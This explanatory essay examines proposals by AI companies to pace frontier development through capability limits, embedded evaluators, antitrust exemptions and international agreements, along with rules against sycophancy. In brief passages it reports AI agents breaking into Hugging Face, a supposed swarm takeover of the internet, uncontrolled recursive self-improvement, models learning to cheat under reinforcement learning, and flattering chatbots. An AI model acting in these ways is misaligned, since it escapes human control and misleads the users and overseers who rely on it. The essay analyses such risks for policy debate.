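If competition makes developers hurry, a rule that slows all of them should let each one be careful without falling behind. Fishing quotas work on the same principle. Officials can enforce a quota by weighing catches and inspecting boats at the dock, but the quota fails if foreign fleets take the fish that local boats leave. Fishers who set a quota among themselves may also break the law against cartels. An agreement between AI developers likewise needs a measurable limit, a way to check compliance, enough participants and legal permission.

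### What the companies proposed

By early September 2026, AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not safely slow the race on their own, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). They were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

Amodei published a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He thought a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

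His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Developers in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

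Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak to show the faults that researchers now need to study. Today's models show those faults, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He asks instead for legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He also proposes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people in control.

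OpenAI had already called for shared safety principles in *AI progress and recommendations*. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He suggested measuring progress by milestones, such as developing a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

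Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that limits on how far AI exceeds human ability should evolve. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that these limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman want to limit the race without ending competition, which they credit with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power.

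Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, dismissed the statement as a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes, 1 December). That is too harsh, since a limit that moves only when safeguards improve could still hold a company back for years. But if each company decides for itself whether the safeguards have improved, Downes is close to right.

### Perplexity as a limit

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers test it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. If the model gave the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its loss is

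L = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

and its perplexity is e^L. A lower figure means better prediction. For example, two models might predict a short line of computer code as follows.

| Correct next token | Probability given by model A | Probability given by model B |
|---|---|---|
| return | 40% | 50% |
| total | 10% | 25% |
| / | 50% | 80% |
| count | 50% | 62.5% |
| **Loss** | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| **Perplexity** | 3.2 | 2.0 |

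Model B is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. Model A is slightly more uncertain than someone choosing among three equally likely options.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. A limit on loss could therefore stop developers before an unforeseen ability appears, whereas tests for dangerous abilities cover only the dangers somebody has thought of.

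Companies' loss figures are hard to compare, partly because their software splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one company's software splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other's splits it into 150, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.60. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second company. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove this problem, but the figures would still be hard to compare because each company tests on its own private code.

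Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss leaves out everything a model learns later through reinforcement learning. By his figures, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

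Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes the same point about a longer period. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress in between.

Kaplan also thinks the measure would be easy to game. To stay within a limit, a company could lower its model's score by leaving some kinds of code out of pretraining and teaching them later. His most serious objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he says "may be a more dangerous path." Such training can teach a model to cheat, so a badly chosen limit could produce models that are less capable but harder to trust.

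The cap might still slow progress considerably. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, abilities now a year away would take about 23 months to arrive, which would give Amodei most of the extra year he wants. But Ivanov doubts that the result applies to them, and companies that could improve their models only after pretraining would probably spend far more on doing so.

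Other proposals for an international agreement limit the computing power used in training. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can check a company's training loss, but better methods let developers achieve more each year with the same chips. A sensible agreement would probably combine several measures, as Pachocki suggests, so that a company could not evade the limit by shifting effort from one stage of training to another.

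### Checking that companies comply

Neither of OpenAI's two November essays names an outside body to verify the limits, according to The Rupture Brief. Kaplan would rely on embedded evaluators. An evaluator working among the engineers could notice a secret training run or a test set chosen to give a misleading score, neither of which would show up in a published score. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

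Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the comparison fails, since bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who works at Anthropic with the company's permission can report a breach but cannot fine anyone for it.

Such a report could still be enough if the race is a coordination game, since rivals could punish cheating by resuming their own work. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, only a penalty larger than the gain from cheating would deter companies.

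The only arrangement the companies have signed so far is weaker than what either essay proposes. On 29 September, Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord could still help with a later agreement to limit training, because outside auditors already working inside a company could check that limit. The White House is considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

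### Permission under antitrust law

American companies that agree to slow down could violate the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output to raise them. They judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Sharing a method for detecting deception in models would probably pass that test. A promise not to sell a better model before a certain date is much riskier. Customers who prove that an illegal agreement cost them money can claim three times their loss.

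The Supreme Court has rejected an argument very similar to the one for a slowdown. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead engineers to design unsafe buildings. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. AI companies could argue that a temporary limit on training is narrower than a ban on bidding, but few lawyers would want to rely on that argument with billions of dollars at stake.

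Courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals, because companies that coordinate on safety can just as easily agree to do less. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls through an arrangement they had presented as cooperation on research. The carmakers settled the case without admitting guilt.

Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had tried to add such an exemption to the annual defence bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects contributors' views on whether existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation or agencies need to give clearer guidance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in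 *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

Congress has allowed limited exemptions from antitrust law before. Under the Defense Production Act, companies have a defense against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A similar exemption for AI could cover training limits and safety tests while leaving prices, customers and wages subject to ordinary antitrust law.

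Legislation would avoid most of the difficulty, because companies can obey a legal limit without colluding to set one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft bill would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models. Under such a law, a company would not have to rely on its rivals' promises.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

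Karpf is suspicious of the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf adds in his newsletter that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

Some of the proposed rules would favour large companies. If audits and embedded evaluators cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue but 40% of the revenue of a new company that earns $50 million. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would exempt the new company until its models caught up.

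A cap on capability binds the leader first. Rivals can keep improving until they reach the same limit, so the leader loses much of its advantage. A company that expected to pull away would have little reason to propose a cap, but one that feared being overtaken might. All the leading companies would also save the cost of training larger models if none of them could use those models to win customers. Their profits could then rise even as their products improved more slowly.

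American cigarette companies wanted something similar in 1969, when they offered to stop advertising on television and radio if Congress exempted them from antitrust law. Congress instead banned the advertisements starting in January 1971, which ended an expensive competition for one another's customers. Cigarette sales rose over the next few years, perhaps partly because broadcasters no longer had to carry as many free warnings about smoking. The companies' interest in the ban was a good reason for someone else to write its terms, though it did not make the ban a bad idea.

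The choice of measure also affects which company has to stop first, so no company should choose it alone. Even a well-intentioned slowdown does some harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If AI speeds up medical research as much as he expects, some patients would die because of a one-year delay, and those deaths have to be weighed against a lower risk of catastrophe.

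### Chinese and open-weight developers

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese developers, who are close behind. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so their real lead is probably longer.

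If American developers slowed to half their present speed and Chinese developers did not slow, a three-month lead would last six months and a seven-month lead would last 14. Only a lead at the upper end of these estimates would give the extra year or two Amodei wants. Chinese developers might also slow somewhat, because they learn from what American companies publish and release. If they slowed to three quarters of their present speed, the three-month lead would last a year.

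Amodei therefore wants to keep American controls on chip exports while seeking an agreement with China. He welcomed the White House's decision in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline does not limit anyone's training, but regular contact could help each government judge whether the other is holding back. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei does not do enough to show that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If a small advantage would not lead to domination, American companies could accept a smaller lead in exchange for better safety.

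Once a developer has published an open-weight model, anyone with enough chips can train it further, and nobody can recall it. An agreed limit would therefore have to apply before publication, and it would not affect models already in circulation. It could still delay the most dangerous abilities if only a few companies can afford the pretraining that produces them.

### What governments would accept

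American companies need their government's help to make any agreement among themselves binding and to negotiate with China. But Donald Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Earlier that month, he had said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. A limit that China also accepted might meet that condition, but a limit on American companies alone would not, unless it barely slowed them.

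*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the office of Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, calls on nations to agree on a principle as a first step: people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact would solve the problem of participation if every member signed it. But countries tend to agree to principles more readily than to numerical limits, and the announced subjects do not include a limit on capability.

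### Competition for attention

None of the limits on capability would stop companies from competing for users' time. A model's loss on a collection of code does not measure whether the model flatters people. OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 came from changes to post-training, so a limit on perplexity would not have prevented it.

A slowdown might even make this competition worse. When New York fixed the price of emissions tests, garages competed by being lenient. If AI companies could no longer win customers with a more capable model, they might try harder to win them with a more agreeable one, or to keep them with a chatbot that remembers so much about them that they are reluctant to leave. But companies that spent less on training would also need less money from advertising.

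Embedded evaluators could help if their duties included checking for flattery and manipulation. They could see whether a company had rejected a more candid model because fewer people returned to it the next day. Amodei wants them to assess models' alignment, which could cover such behaviour, but his reasons for the plan are concerns about loss of control, misuse and economic disruption.

Rules on advertising would act more directly. A government could ban advertisements in chatbot conversations, or stop companies from targeting them based on what users confide. A ban would remove one reason to prolong conversations, but companies that rely on subscriptions would still gain from users' attachment. Restricting targeting would protect privacy, but longer conversations would remain just as profitable.

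Design rules can also apply to subscription products. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, makes companies remind users they know are children, at least every three hours, to take a break. It also requires a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide and lets injured users sue. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier draft that would have required companies to take steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals and other ways of encouraging more use. That provision came closest to addressing the behaviour critics most fear. The draft Senate bill would override state AI laws, so depending on its final wording, a law meant to slow the race for capability could weaken rules on competition for attention.

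Regulators could also require companies to test chatbots for sycophancy before release. They might use disputes in which independent readers agree the user was wrong, and limit how often a chatbot can take the user's side. Companies could learn to pass a fixed set of disputes, so regulators would need to keep writing new ones. A rule against political flattery would be harder to defend in the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to decide what is a fair answer about abortion or immigration.

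Courts have already begun to consider liability for how AI products are designed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed design-defect claims over Character.AI's app to proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case settled before trial, so it did not establish how far such claims can go. Courts are also better suited to handling a death or serious injury than a family quarrel made worse by flattering advice, because the harm from a quarrel is hard to value in money.

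Rules of this kind need far less international cooperation than a limit on capability. A country can apply them to every chatbot sold to its residents, wherever the developer is based, and its companies do not lose a military or scientific lead by obeying. The rules would not cover open-weight models that people run on their own computers, but most people use an app. Companies would still worry about losing users to a rival that ignored the rules, as Meta did when it made part of its settlement conditional on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits. A law that covers all of them removes that worry without an agreement among the companies.
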